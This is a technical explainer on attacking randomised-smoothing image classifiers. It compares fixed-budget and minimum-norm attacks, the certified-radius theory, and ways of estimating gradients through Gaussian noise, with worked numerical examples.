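# Gradient attacks on randomised-smoothing classifiers: the strongest example within a budget and the closest example

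## Smoothed classifiers and the two ways to pose an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a typical one, a photograph that a standard network recognises as a curly-coated retriever but labels a microwave after a faint pattern is added to the pixels. Researchers have proposed many training methods to make networks resist such changes, but stronger attacks have since broken most of these methods.

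Randomised smoothing is a provable defence that replaces a network's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The vote can be used to calculate a distance within which no alteration changes the outcome. This distance is usually conservative, so people also attack smoothed classifiers to find the distance at which they actually fail. Most of these attacks follow gradients, and they come in two formulations. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size for the alteration and searches for the most damaging one within that limit. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction.

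"Large" and "small" here refer to the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. For images, the coordinates are pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that a change of norm 1 on this scale could move one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8 on the usual 0 to 255 range. The attacks also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. Against a smoothed classifier, the attacker also knows the noise level, but not the particular noise that the defender will draw.

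### From a base classifier to a vote

Four symbols are enough for everything that follows.

- f is the base classifier, an ordinary network that takes an input x and returns one label.
- F is the same network one step earlier, when it still has a probability for every class. F(x)_c is the probability for class c, and f(x) is the class with the largest one.
- g is the smoothed classifier. It returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise η is added to the input: g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).
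- G holds the smoothed probabilities, the average of F over the same noise: G(x) = E[F(x + η)].

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The defender picks it once, for all inputs.

g counts votes, while G averages probabilities. The difference looks minor but it decides how an attack has to work. As x moves, g stays constant and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. G changes smoothly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore look for adversarial examples of G, and then judge and certify g.

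The noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbations. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, whereas the perturbations have lengths around 1. In Cohen and colleagues' interpretation, the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones. A network trained only on clean images may classify x + η badly, because noise this large makes it unlike any of the training images. They therefore trained f on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ.

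### The certified radius

Suppose that f, run on noisy copies of x, returns class A with probability p_A, and returns the runner-up class with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.1. R is the certified radius. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design.

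With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A 60% majority gives a radius of 0.25σ, 84% gives σ, and 99% gives 2.3σ. The radius increases less when the majority goes from 50% to 60% than when it goes from 98% to 99%.

The formula is easier to understand when vote shares are measured on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Salman and colleagues give a short proof that if any function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise of level σ, Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. On this scale, a perturbation δ therefore lowers the share of class A by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises the share of any rival by at most the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. No rival can tie with A until 2‖δ‖/σ reaches Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). Solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

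The bound of 1/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale follows from the case σ = 1. If h is the function being smoothed, the slope of its noisy average in a direction u equals the average of h(x + η) times the component of η along u. For a given average p, this slope is largest when h is 1 for the noise draws farthest along u, which fill a half-space, and 0 for the rest. That maximum is the normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). Applying Φ⁻¹ divides the slope by the same density, so the maximum becomes exactly 1, or 1/σ for general σ. Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of the raw probability, but this looser bound cannot certify a radius above about 0.63σ, however lopsided the vote.

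Cohen and colleagues derived the same half-space from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful test between two distributions. For a given shift δ, the base classifier whose vote share for class A falls the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and that share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The bound is tight because this worst case is itself a valid classifier. For any perturbation longer than R, there is some f with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its prediction, so no radius larger than R can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same construction.

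A real network is one particular f, though, and may be far from the worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme example on the number line with σ = 1. Let f return class 2 on an interval around zero and class 1 everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.61 to 0.61, then at x = 0 class 1 gets 54% of the vote, for a certified radius of 0.1. Moving x away from zero in either direction puts fewer of the noisy samples inside the interval, so class 1 gains votes, g never changes its prediction, and the true radius is infinite. Widening the interval until class 1's share at zero is barely above 50% makes the certified radius as small as one likes.

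Attacks can measure this slack. Let r* be the smallest perturbation norm that changes g's prediction at x. The certified radius is a lower bound on r*, and the perturbation norm of any adversarial example an attack finds is an upper bound.

### Prediction and certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so in practice the defender samples. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures.

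The prediction procedure runs f on n noisy copies of x and counts the labels. It then tests whether the counts of the two most frequent labels could plausibly come from a fair coin. If the test rejects the fair coin at level α, the procedure returns the most frequent label. Otherwise it abstains, which keeps the probability of returning a class other than g(x) at or below α. With n = 100, α = 0.001 and only two labels occurring, the procedure returns a label only if it appears at least 67 times.

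Certification takes more draws.

1. Use a small first sample (100 draws in their experiments) to guess the winning class.
2. Use a large fresh sample (100,000 draws) to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. The bound fails with probability at most α.
3. Assume the worst about the rest of the vote, namely that it all goes to a single rival, so that p_B is 1 minus that lower bound.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

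Even a unanimous vote leaves some uncertainty about p_A, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ with 100,000 draws and α = 0.001. Certifying larger radii therefore needs a larger σ, which makes the noisy images harder to classify. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 got 67% of test images right and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.0, but plain accuracy fell to 44%.

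An attacker can also aim for abstention, a weaker goal than misclassification. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who lowers the correct class's share of the vote to just over one half can make the sampled classifier abstain most of the time. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the prediction of g, which has not changed. They suggest that a variant of the theorem could certify a margin of victory instead.

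### The two optimisation problems

Let y be the correct label and ℓ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The fixed-budget attacker solves

maximise ℓ(G(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

and the minimum-norm attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over δ, subject to g(x + δ) ≠ y.

For images, both problems also require x + δ to be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log G(x + δ)_y, so the fixed-budget attacker tries to lower the smoothed probability of the correct class. The gradient depends a good deal on where the averaging over noise happens in this expression. Both problems also have targeted versions, in which the attacker wants the classifier to predict one specific wrong class.

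The two ways to pose an attack have several names. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls them the max-loss form and the min-radius form, and notes that the min-radius form is older. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) contrasts maximum-confidence with minimum-norm attacks. Salman and colleagues distinguish the "best" adversarial example from the "closest" one.

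In the fixed-budget problem, the constraint applies only to δ. If a gradient step makes δ too long, the attacker shrinks it back to length ε and continues. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). In the minimum-norm problem, the constraint applies to the classifier's prediction, and Rony and colleagues observe that no simple projection can restore it. For this reason, they call finding the closest adversarial example the harder task. Their algorithm, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), doesn't need such a projection. After each step, it tests whether the current point already fools the classifier, then shortens δ if it does and lengthens δ if it doesn't.

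### What exact solvers would find

If both problems had exact solvers, and the fixed-budget solver found a misclassified point whenever its ball contained one, the choice between the two problems would hardly matter.

Take an input with smallest successful norm r*. If ε is below r*, every point in the ball of radius ε keeps the correct label and no attack with that budget can succeed. If ε is r* or more, the ball contains at least one point that works. So the fixed-budget attack succeeds exactly when ε ≥ r*, and robust accuracy at budget ε, meaning the share of test inputs that no perturbation within the budget can flip, is the share of inputs with r* > ε. (An input that g gets wrong from the start has r* = 0.)

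Five test inputs with r* equal to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 would give a robust accuracy of 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.25, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. Pintor and colleagues count this as the main advantage of minimum-norm attacks for evaluation, because one run per input gives the radii, which determine the accuracy at every budget. Finding a radius with a fixed-budget attack takes repeated runs, with the search interval halved after each run according to whether the attack succeeded. Seven runs locate a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.01.

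A single budget gives one point on each classifier's curve, and two curves can cross, so the ranking can depend on the budget. If one classifier has r* = 0.6 on every input and another has r* = 0.3 on half of them and 1.5 on the rest, the first has the higher robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 (100% against 50%), but the second does at ε = 1.0 (50% against 0%). Liang and colleagues criticise the standard practice of ranking models at one preset ε for this reason, and add that they could find no rigorous justification for the usual values.

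Real attacks give only an upper bound on the curve. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack, can exceed true robust accuracy because the attack may have missed an adversarial example. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, except with the small failure probability that α allows.

### Where the equivalence breaks

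Neither problem is convex when a deep network is involved, and an attack can stall at a local optimum or stop too soon. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a popular evaluation package, well past the default number of iterations on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100. They found that the default limit usually ended the search too early. The number of iterations needed to reach the best solution varied from image to image, so no single limit would have suited all of them.

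They also tested the equivalence almost directly. They used a general-purpose constrained optimiser for both forms, first to estimate the smallest successful radius for each of 60 CIFAR-10 images, and then to run the fixed-budget attack with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times that radius. Exact solvers would leave robust accuracy at 100% and 0%. The results were 98.33% and 13% when distance was measured in the ℓ1.5 norm, and 93.33% and 1% in the ℓ8 norm.

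The misses at 1.2 are failures of the fixed-budget solver. For about one image in eight under the exponent 1.5, it found no adversarial example inside the ball, although the minimum-norm run had already found one there. The misses at 0.8 are failures of the minimum-norm solver, whose supposedly smallest radius was at least a quarter too large. Both kinds of error make the classifier look more robust than it is. A failed minimum-norm search is more informative, because as long as it has crossed the boundary it still yields an adversarial example and a valid, if loose, upper bound on r*, while a failed fixed-budget search yields neither.

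Similar averages can mask differences on individual images. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, Liang and colleagues' optimiser found a mean radius of 1.00 and the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack found 1.02, but the differences on individual images had a standard deviation of 0.25. All of these experiments used ordinary networks with exact gradients. With a smoothed classifier, the attacker has to estimate every gradient and every success test from noise samples, so the discrepancies are probably no smaller.

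Raising the loss is also a different thing from changing the label, and this one would survive even a perfect solver. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. With many classes that probability can fall a long way while remaining the largest. Suppose the ball contains two candidate points:

- At P the correct class has smoothed probability 0.30 and seven others have 0.10 each.
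- At Q the correct class has 0.35, one rival has 0.40, and the remaining 0.25 is scattered.

The cross-entropy loss is −log 0.30 = 1.20 at P and −log 0.35 = 1.05 at Q. Maximising it exactly selects P, where the prediction is still correct, so the attack fails although Q would have worked. The minimum-norm problem avoids this failure because its constraint is on the predicted label. A fixed-budget attack also avoids it with a margin loss, which compares the correct class with its strongest rival. Pintor and colleagues use a margin loss that is negative only when the input is misclassified. This loss is +0.20 at P and −0.05 at Q, so minimising it selects Q.

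It is hard to say how often this happens. Cohen and colleagues observed that most votes outside the leading class tend to go to a single runner-up. If that pattern holds under attack, lowering the correct class's probability mostly raises that of one other class, and the two goals roughly coincide. But they observed the pattern when certifying ordinary test images, and an attacker can search for exceptions.

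G, which supplies the gradient, can also disagree with g, which decides whether the attack has worked. Suppose there are two classes, and F gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on 51% of the noisy copies and 0.05 on the other 49%. The correct class wins the vote with 51%, but its average probability is only about 0.31, so an attacker who looked only at G would wrongly conclude that the attack had worked. The reverse can happen when f is narrowly wrong on most noisy copies and confidently right on the others.

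Salman and colleagues report that attacking G found good adversarial examples for g in their experiments, and they give a reason why it should. The probabilities in F come from a softmax, which one can sharpen by multiplying its input scores by a constant β. An ordinary network has β = 1. As β grows, each noisy copy's probabilities approach a vote of 1 or 0, so G approaches the true vote shares that determine g's prediction. But the objective also becomes closer to a step function, and they leave open whether a larger β would help an attacker on balance.

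Even when both attacks succeed, they return different points. The minimum-norm attack ends at the boundary, and although it may have several solutions, they all have the same radius. When ε is well above r*, a fixed-budget attack has a whole region of successful points, and the loss, the starting point and the solver all influence which one it returns. Liang and colleagues show that such budgets are common. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, they found a median radius of about 7.3 on CIFAR-10 images, where evaluators customarily set the budget to 12.

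### A flat boundary half a unit away

We can compute most of this by hand when the decision boundary is a single plane. Suppose f has two classes separated by a plane, x is on the correct side at a distance of 0.5, and σ = 0.5. Suppose also that F assigns probability 1 to the class on its input's side of the plane, so that G equals the vote shares.

Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the plane matters, and it is normal with standard deviation 0.5. The vote share of the correct class is the probability that this component does not carry x across, which is Φ(0.5/0.5) = Φ(1) = 0.84. The certified radius is

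R = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.84) − Φ⁻¹(0.16)) = 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5.

This equals the distance to the plane. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier never changes its predictions, and that the certified radius always equals the true one. At α = 0.001, a defender who estimates the radius by sampling will certify slightly less, about 0.49 with 100,000 draws and about 0.42 with 1,000.

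An attacker who moves x straight towards the plane by a distance s reduces the correct class's vote share to Φ((0.5 − s)/0.5). An exact fixed-budget attack moves x by the full budget in that direction.

| Attack | Norm of the returned δ | Vote share of the correct class | Label from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 | correct |
| Fixed budget, ε = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.58 | correct |
| Minimum norm | 0.5 | 0.50 | tie |
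| Fixed budget, ε = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 | wrong |
| Fixed budget, ε = 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | wrong |

The attack fails with a budget of 0.4 and succeeds with a budget of 0.6 because r* = 0.5. The minimum-norm answer is strictly a limit, since the two classes tie at 0.5, where g is undefined, and any slightly longer step flips the label.

The failed attack at 0.4 still does some harm. The correct class wins with 58% of the vote, but a defender who takes 100 draws and needs 67 votes to return a class will abstain about 19 times out of 20. At the minimum-norm point, where the true split is even, the defender will almost certainly abstain.

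The last row shows how far apart the returned points can be. With a budget of 1.0, the attacker gets an example that g misclassifies with 84% of the vote, the same share that the correct class received on the original. This example is twice as far from the original as necessary, and the attack's success alone shows only that r* is at most 1.0. Cross-entropy does determine which point is returned, because the loss keeps rising as δ continues straight past the plane. If the loss depends only on whether the label is wrong, every point of the ball beyond the plane is equally good, including points that have moved up to 0.87 sideways.

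The two formulations also respond differently to the noise level. Reducing σ to 0.25 puts the plane two standard deviations away and raises the vote share at x to 0.98. The radius is still 0.5, and the minimum-norm example is still at distance 0.5 from x, with the vote split evenly. But at the fixed-budget example for ε = 1.0, the correct class's vote share falls from 16% to 2%.

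## The gradient of a smoothed classifier

PGD and DDN both use a gradient to determine which way to move the input. For an ordinary network, backpropagation (the chain rule applied layer by layer) gives the exact gradient in one pass. For a smoothed classifier, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from m noisy copies of the input. There are several natural ways to do this, and Salman and colleagues warn that the choice "can dramatically change the performance of the attack".

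Below, x is the attack's current input, η_1 to η_m are the attacker's noise draws, and p_i = F(x + η_i)_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y on the i-th noisy copy.

### Why votes give no gradient

The label from g is constant between jumps, but the vote shares that determine it have a useful gradient. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes these shares smooth functions of x, even though each vote is 0 or 1.

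Backpropagation can't find this gradient. The attacker would differentiate the vote on each noisy copy of the input and average the results. But a tiny change to the input almost never changes the vote on a given copy, so the derivatives and their average are all zero. The vote share changes only through noise draws that land exactly on the decision boundary, and a finite sample almost never contains one.

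The probabilities in F do respond to tiny moves. For them, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇G(x)_y = E[∇F(x + η)_y].

The attacker can therefore backpropagate through each noisy copy and average the results, which is why gradient attacks work on G.

### Two objectives that look alike

With cross-entropy as the loss, the attacker still has to choose whether to average over the noise after taking the logarithm or before.

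- The average loss is A(x) = E[−log F(x + η)_y].
- The loss of the average is J(x) = −log E[F(x + η)_y] = −log G(x)_y.

To test how tight their certified radii were on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues searched for adversarial examples beyond the certified radius by maximising the average loss, using 20 steps of length 0.1 and 1,000 noise draws per step. They took this objective from an earlier paper and conceded in an appendix that it was not really the objective of interest, because an attacker needs some wrong class to get at least as many votes as the correct one.

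Salman and colleagues describe that attack as ineffective and replace its objective with J. They say that maximising A searches for an adversarial example of the base classifier that happens to remain adversarial under Gaussian noise, whereas maximising J directly lowers the smoothed probability of the correct class.

Because −log is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that A is never smaller than J. It is therefore sensible for a defender to minimise A, since lowering an upper bound on J tends to lower J. Cohen and colleagues use this argument to justify training on noisy images. The inequality doesn't help an attacker, who wants to raise J, because raising an upper bound on J doesn't guarantee that J rises.

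The two can differ even with only two classes, two noisy copies and two points for the attacker to choose between.

| | p_1 | p_2 | Average loss | Loss of the average | Votes for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point P | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 of 2 |
| Point Q | 0.95 | 0.001 | 3.48 | 0.74 | 1 of 2 |

The average loss favours Q by a wide margin because the network misclassifies one copy there with extreme confidence. But each copy counts as one vote, however confident the network is. J favours P, where both copies vote for the wrong class.

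### How the noisy copies are weighted

Both objectives use the same ingredients, namely the loss gradients of the individual copies, and differ only in how they weight them. Write ℓ_i = −log p_i for the loss on copy i. Then ∇p_i = −p_i∇ℓ_i, and applying the chain rule to J, estimated from m copies, gives

∇J(x) ≈ w_1∇ℓ_1 + … + w_m∇ℓ_m, with w_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_m).

So J weights each copy by its share of the correct-class probability. The average loss gives every copy the same weight, 1/m.

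Suppose two copies have p_1 = 0.9 and p_2 = 0.01, so the network still classifies the first correctly but misclassifies the second. J gives them weights of 0.989 and 0.011. These weights overstate the difference because the copies' loss gradients also differ in size. We can account for this by comparing each objective's slope with respect to a copy's logit margin z, the difference between the network's scores for the two classes before the softmax. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the slope of −log p with respect to z has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 for the correctly classified copy and 0.99 for the misclassified one.

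- Under the average loss, the pulls are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The copy that is already fooled gets about ten times the pull of the other.
- Under J, they are 0.989 × 0.1 = 0.099 and 0.011 × 0.99 = 0.011. The copy that is not yet fooled gets about nine times the pull.

How far the input moves also depends on how sensitive each margin is to the pixels, which no choice of objective can change.

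More generally, the pull under J is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls on both sides, so a copy with p = 0.9999 gets very little too. Copies near the decision boundary, whose votes are the easiest to change, get the most. Under the average loss, the pull is proportional to 1 − p, so as the attack fools more copies, more of the total pull goes into fooling those copies further. I think this is the main reason to expect the average loss to do badly, and it would hold even with unlimited samples.

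An attacker can also average the raw scores, before the softmax. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, did this to turn images into convincing members of a chosen class. They maximised the average raw score of that class, which pulls equally on every copy. Their attacks were targeted, which also changes how the average loss behaves. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the average of −log F for the wrong class. By Jensen's inequality, this average is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged probability, so making it small ensures that the loss is small too. For the same two copies, the total pull divides as follows.

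| What the attacker optimises | Copy with p = 0.9 | Copy with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, untargeted | 9% | 91% |
| Average loss, targeted at the wrong class | 99% | 1% |
| Average raw score of the wrong class | 50% | 50% |
| Loss of the averaged probability | 90% | 10% |

With only two classes, the last row is the same for targeted and untargeted attacks, because lowering one averaged probability raises the other by the same amount.

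Papers disagree about whether SmoothAdv, the attack of Salman and colleagues, averages raw scores before the softmax or probabilities after it. In *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019) write SmoothAdv with the average inside the softmax and present the version with the average outside as their own variant, "expectation PGD". But the formula in Salman and colleagues' paper already has the average outside the softmax. For the two copies above, averaging the raw scores first gives a correct-class probability of 0.23, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.455. Anyone comparing reported results for the two attacks should check which quantity the code averages.

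### The softmax temperature

An attacker can raise β, the constant that sharpens the softmax, to bring G closer to g. By the same algebra, the slope of p with respect to the original margin is then βp(1 − p), with p computed from the sharpened scores. At β = 1, a copy with p = 0.9 has a slope of 0.09. Raising β to 4 reduces the slope on that copy to about 0.0006, but increases the slope on a copy exactly on the boundary from 0.25 to 1.

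A larger β therefore concentrates the gradient on copies in a band roughly 1/β wide around the boundary. Fewer of the m copies land in the band, so the estimate gets noisier. In the limit of infinite β, every sampled gradient is zero, as it is for votes.

This suggests that the best β depends on m, since an attacker with many samples can afford a narrower band.

### The plug-in estimator

The usual way to estimate the gradient of J is to replace the expectation with an average over m draws and differentiate the result:

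∇J(x) ≈ ∇[−log((p_1 + … + p_m)/m)] = −(∇p_1 + … + ∇p_m)/(p_1 + … + p_m).

This is the plug-in estimator. It is biased because the expected logarithm of an average over a few draws differs from the logarithm of the true mean. Kaur and colleagues say they know of no unbiased estimator for this loss.

The bias can be large. Suppose the noise produces copies with p = 0.9 and p = 0.01 equally often. The true J is 0.79, but the plug-in loss averages 2.36 with one draw and 1.57 with two. With one draw, the plug-in loss is −log p_1, so its expected value is the average loss A. As m grows, the expected value moves from A towards J.

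Salman and colleagues nevertheless got their strongest attacks from this estimator. The bias does little harm because PGD and DDN both rescale the gradient to a chosen length before each step. The estimator's numerator, divided by m, is an unbiased estimate of −∇G(x)_y, the direction that lowers the smoothed probability fastest. Its denominator is positive, so it changes only the length of the estimate, and the rescaling removes that change. Both attacks therefore take exactly the same step as they would if the attacker dropped the logarithm and followed the unbiased estimate for G.

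The rescaling also has a side effect when m is small. In a larger batch, a copy that the network classifies with high confidence has a tiny gradient and barely affects the sum. If it is the only copy in the batch, the attack rescales its gradient and takes a full step along it. Twenty steps with one draw each therefore lose the weighting by p(1 − p) that made J a good objective, so they are not equivalent to one step with twenty draws, even if the total distance is the same.

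### A gradient without backpropagation

There is also an unbiased estimator that never differentiates the network. G(x) averages F over a Gaussian density centred at x, so moving x is the same as moving the density. One can therefore differentiate the density, whose formula is known, and leave F alone. This gives an identity known as Stein's lemma:

∇G(x)_y = E[(η/σ²) · F(x + η)_y].

The attacker draws noise, multiplies each draw by the resulting probability, and averages the products. Directions in which the noise tends to raise the probability get a positive coefficient. The method saves memory because the attacker doesn't need to store the network's intermediate values. It also works when F returns only a vote for one class, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the true vote shares without replacing them with softmax probabilities.

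Salman and colleagues found this attack quite weak across the numbers of samples they tried. They suspected that high variance was the cause, and a rough calculation supports this.

1. A noise draw for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about σ√3072 = 55σ. Dividing by σ² gives 55/σ, and at σ = 0.25 a single term of the average has norm up to about 222.
2. The true gradient is much shorter. The slope bound behind the certified radius limits it to the normal density at Φ⁻¹(G(x)_y), divided by σ, and this is at most 0.4/0.25 = 1.6.
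3. Averaging m independent draws divides the error by √m. With 128 draws, that reduces 222 only to about 20, still more than ten times the longest possible true gradient.

Setting the two bounds equal shows how many draws would bring the error down to the size of the signal. The answer is 2π times the number of coordinates, whatever σ is. That means about 19,000 draws for CIFAR-10 and nearly a million for a 224 × 224 colour image of the kind used with ImageNet. (If F returns votes and they split evenly, half the terms are zero and half as many draws suffice.)

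Two standard tricks reduce the variance. The first subtracts a constant baseline b, close to the average, from F(x + η)_y. This leaves the expectation unchanged because η has mean zero. The second draws the noise in pairs, η and −η, and uses the difference between the two outputs, which cancels anything they have in common.

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of σ = 0.25, so that the correct class gets 84% of the vote. The true gradient then has length 0.97. With 128 evaluations of the network, the error has a typical length of about 18 for the plain estimator, 7 with a baseline of 0.84, and 8 with 64 pairs. When the vote is evenly split, pairs gain nothing over the plain estimator, because the two votes always disagree and the second adds no information. Both tricks are worth using, but neither solves the main problem, which is that each draw probes only one random direction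 in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

Backpropagation computes the slope along all 3,072 input dimensions at once. If F changes smoothly across a flat boundary, every noisy copy's gradient is perpendicular to that boundary, so a single draw gives the exact direction. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the gradients at different noisy copies point in different directions, and the attacker needs m large enough to average out the differences.

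For attackers who estimate slopes by finite differences, pairing means comparing the output at x with the output at x + μu, where μ is a small step in a direction u. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) analyses this estimator against a defence that randomly answers each query with one of two similar functions. If different functions answer the two queries, the estimate gains an error equal to the gap between the functions divided by μ. A gap of 0.01 and a step of 0.001 give an error of 10. The error averages to zero, but its variance grows in proportion to 1/μ².

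Using the same random draw for both queries removes this error. An attacker who queries a remote system can't do this, but a white-box attacker on a smoothed classifier draws the noise and can add the same noise to both points.

### Fresh noise or the same noise at every step

The attacker can draw new noise at every step or draw m samples once and reuse them. With fresh noise, the errors in successive gradient estimates are independent, so they partly cancel over the attack. But the step direction also fluctuates, and the attacker can't tell whether the estimated loss rose because the perturbation improved or because the new noise samples happened to be easier to misclassify.

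When the attack reuses its noise, it maximises one fixed function, the loss of the average over those m copies. Its gradients are exact for that function, and progress is easy to measure. Salman and colleagues reuse the noise throughout each attack during training and say that, intuitively, this helps stabilise the attack, but they don't report a comparison with fresh noise.

The attack can overfit to the sampled noise. A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, and with m = 8 it has to fool only eight noisy copies, so its success can depend on peculiarities of those eight noise patterns that no other draw shares. With m = 1, the attack is an ordinary attack on the base classifier at one shifted point, x + η_1.

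Overfitting to the attacker's noise draws can only weaken an attack that is evaluated with independent noise. Salman and colleagues run the defender's prediction procedure with 100,000 draws, so a perturbation that works only on the attacker's noisy copies counts as a failed attack and raises empirical robust accuracy. Overfitting is a greater risk for attacks such as DDN, which decide during the run whether they have succeeded, if they make that decision with the same draws they use for optimisation.

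### How many samples are enough

Salman and colleagues measured the effect of m by attacking the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues with 20 steps of PGD, varying m from 1 to 128 samples per step. With one sample, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD that ignored the smoothing and attacked the base classifier. It got stronger as m increased, and they saw no noticeable gain beyond 128.

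They don't explain the result for one sample, but the size of the noise is probably a large part of the reason. The noise is so much larger than the perturbation that the gradient at a single noisy copy is taken at a point far from x, in an arbitrary direction. The gradient at x is not the gradient of G either, but x is at least the centre of the noise distribution.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to m. Nemcovsky and colleagues point out that k steps with M samples each take about as much computation as ordinary PGD with k × M steps. Twenty steps of 128 samples require 2,560 gradient computations per image. Cohen and colleagues' attack on the average loss used 20,000, about eight times as many, so a shortage of samples is unlikely to explain its weakness. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two experiments used different datasets.

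I would not treat 128 as a general threshold. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a similar experiment on another kind of stochastic defence, with perturbations limited by the largest change to any pixel, and finds that the number of samples needed depends on the budget:

- At a budget of 1/255, going from 5 to 20 samples per step lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and only 1.1 of those came from the step from 10 to 20.
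- At budgets from 4/255 to 8/255, going from 5 to 20 samples lowered it by about 19 points. At 8/255, the step from 10 to 20 still accounted for 6.3.

An evaluator who chooses the number of samples, m, at a small perturbation budget may be using too few at a large one. The resulting curve would then overstate the defence's robustness most at large budgets.

Kaur and colleagues saw little difference beyond 20 samples, but they judged by eye whether the images resembled the target class. They also allowed perturbations of norm 40 and took 300 steps, which gives the errors much more chance to cancel.

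### Expectation over transformation

Averaging sampled gradients predates attacks on certified smoothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made it a standard tool for evaluating randomised defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), under the name expectation over transformation. They examined nine uncertified defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Randomness can do this because a gradient computed for one random draw may not apply to the next.

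*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes the method as repeatedly sampling the gradient of the loss and taking the mean. For a smoothed classifier with cross-entropy, this gives the gradient of the average loss A, with the weighting problem described above. SmoothAdv also averages over samples, but does so inside the logarithm. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explicitly states the usual method's assumption that the expectation and the loss can be exchanged. By Jensen's inequality, this exchange is exact only when p is the same on every draw.

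The order of averaging matters even for a defence that answers from a single random draw. The attacker wants to lower this defence's chance of answering correctly, which is the vote share of the correct class, and G is a closer proxy for that share than the average cross-entropy is.

The question of what to average also arises for purification defences, which use a generative model to clean the input, usually with considerable randomness, before an ordinary network classifies it. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) recommends attacking the expected prediction over many purifications run in parallel, which corresponds to attacking G. It recommends this partly to make the evaluation reproducible.

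*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* is more sceptical about averaging in general. It argues that expectation over transformation is a transfer attack, meaning one computed on one system and used on another, because the attacker optimises against an average while the defence responds with its own random draw. In its experiments on purification defences, the averaged gradient correlated only slightly better with the test-time gradient than a gradient from a different random configuration did.

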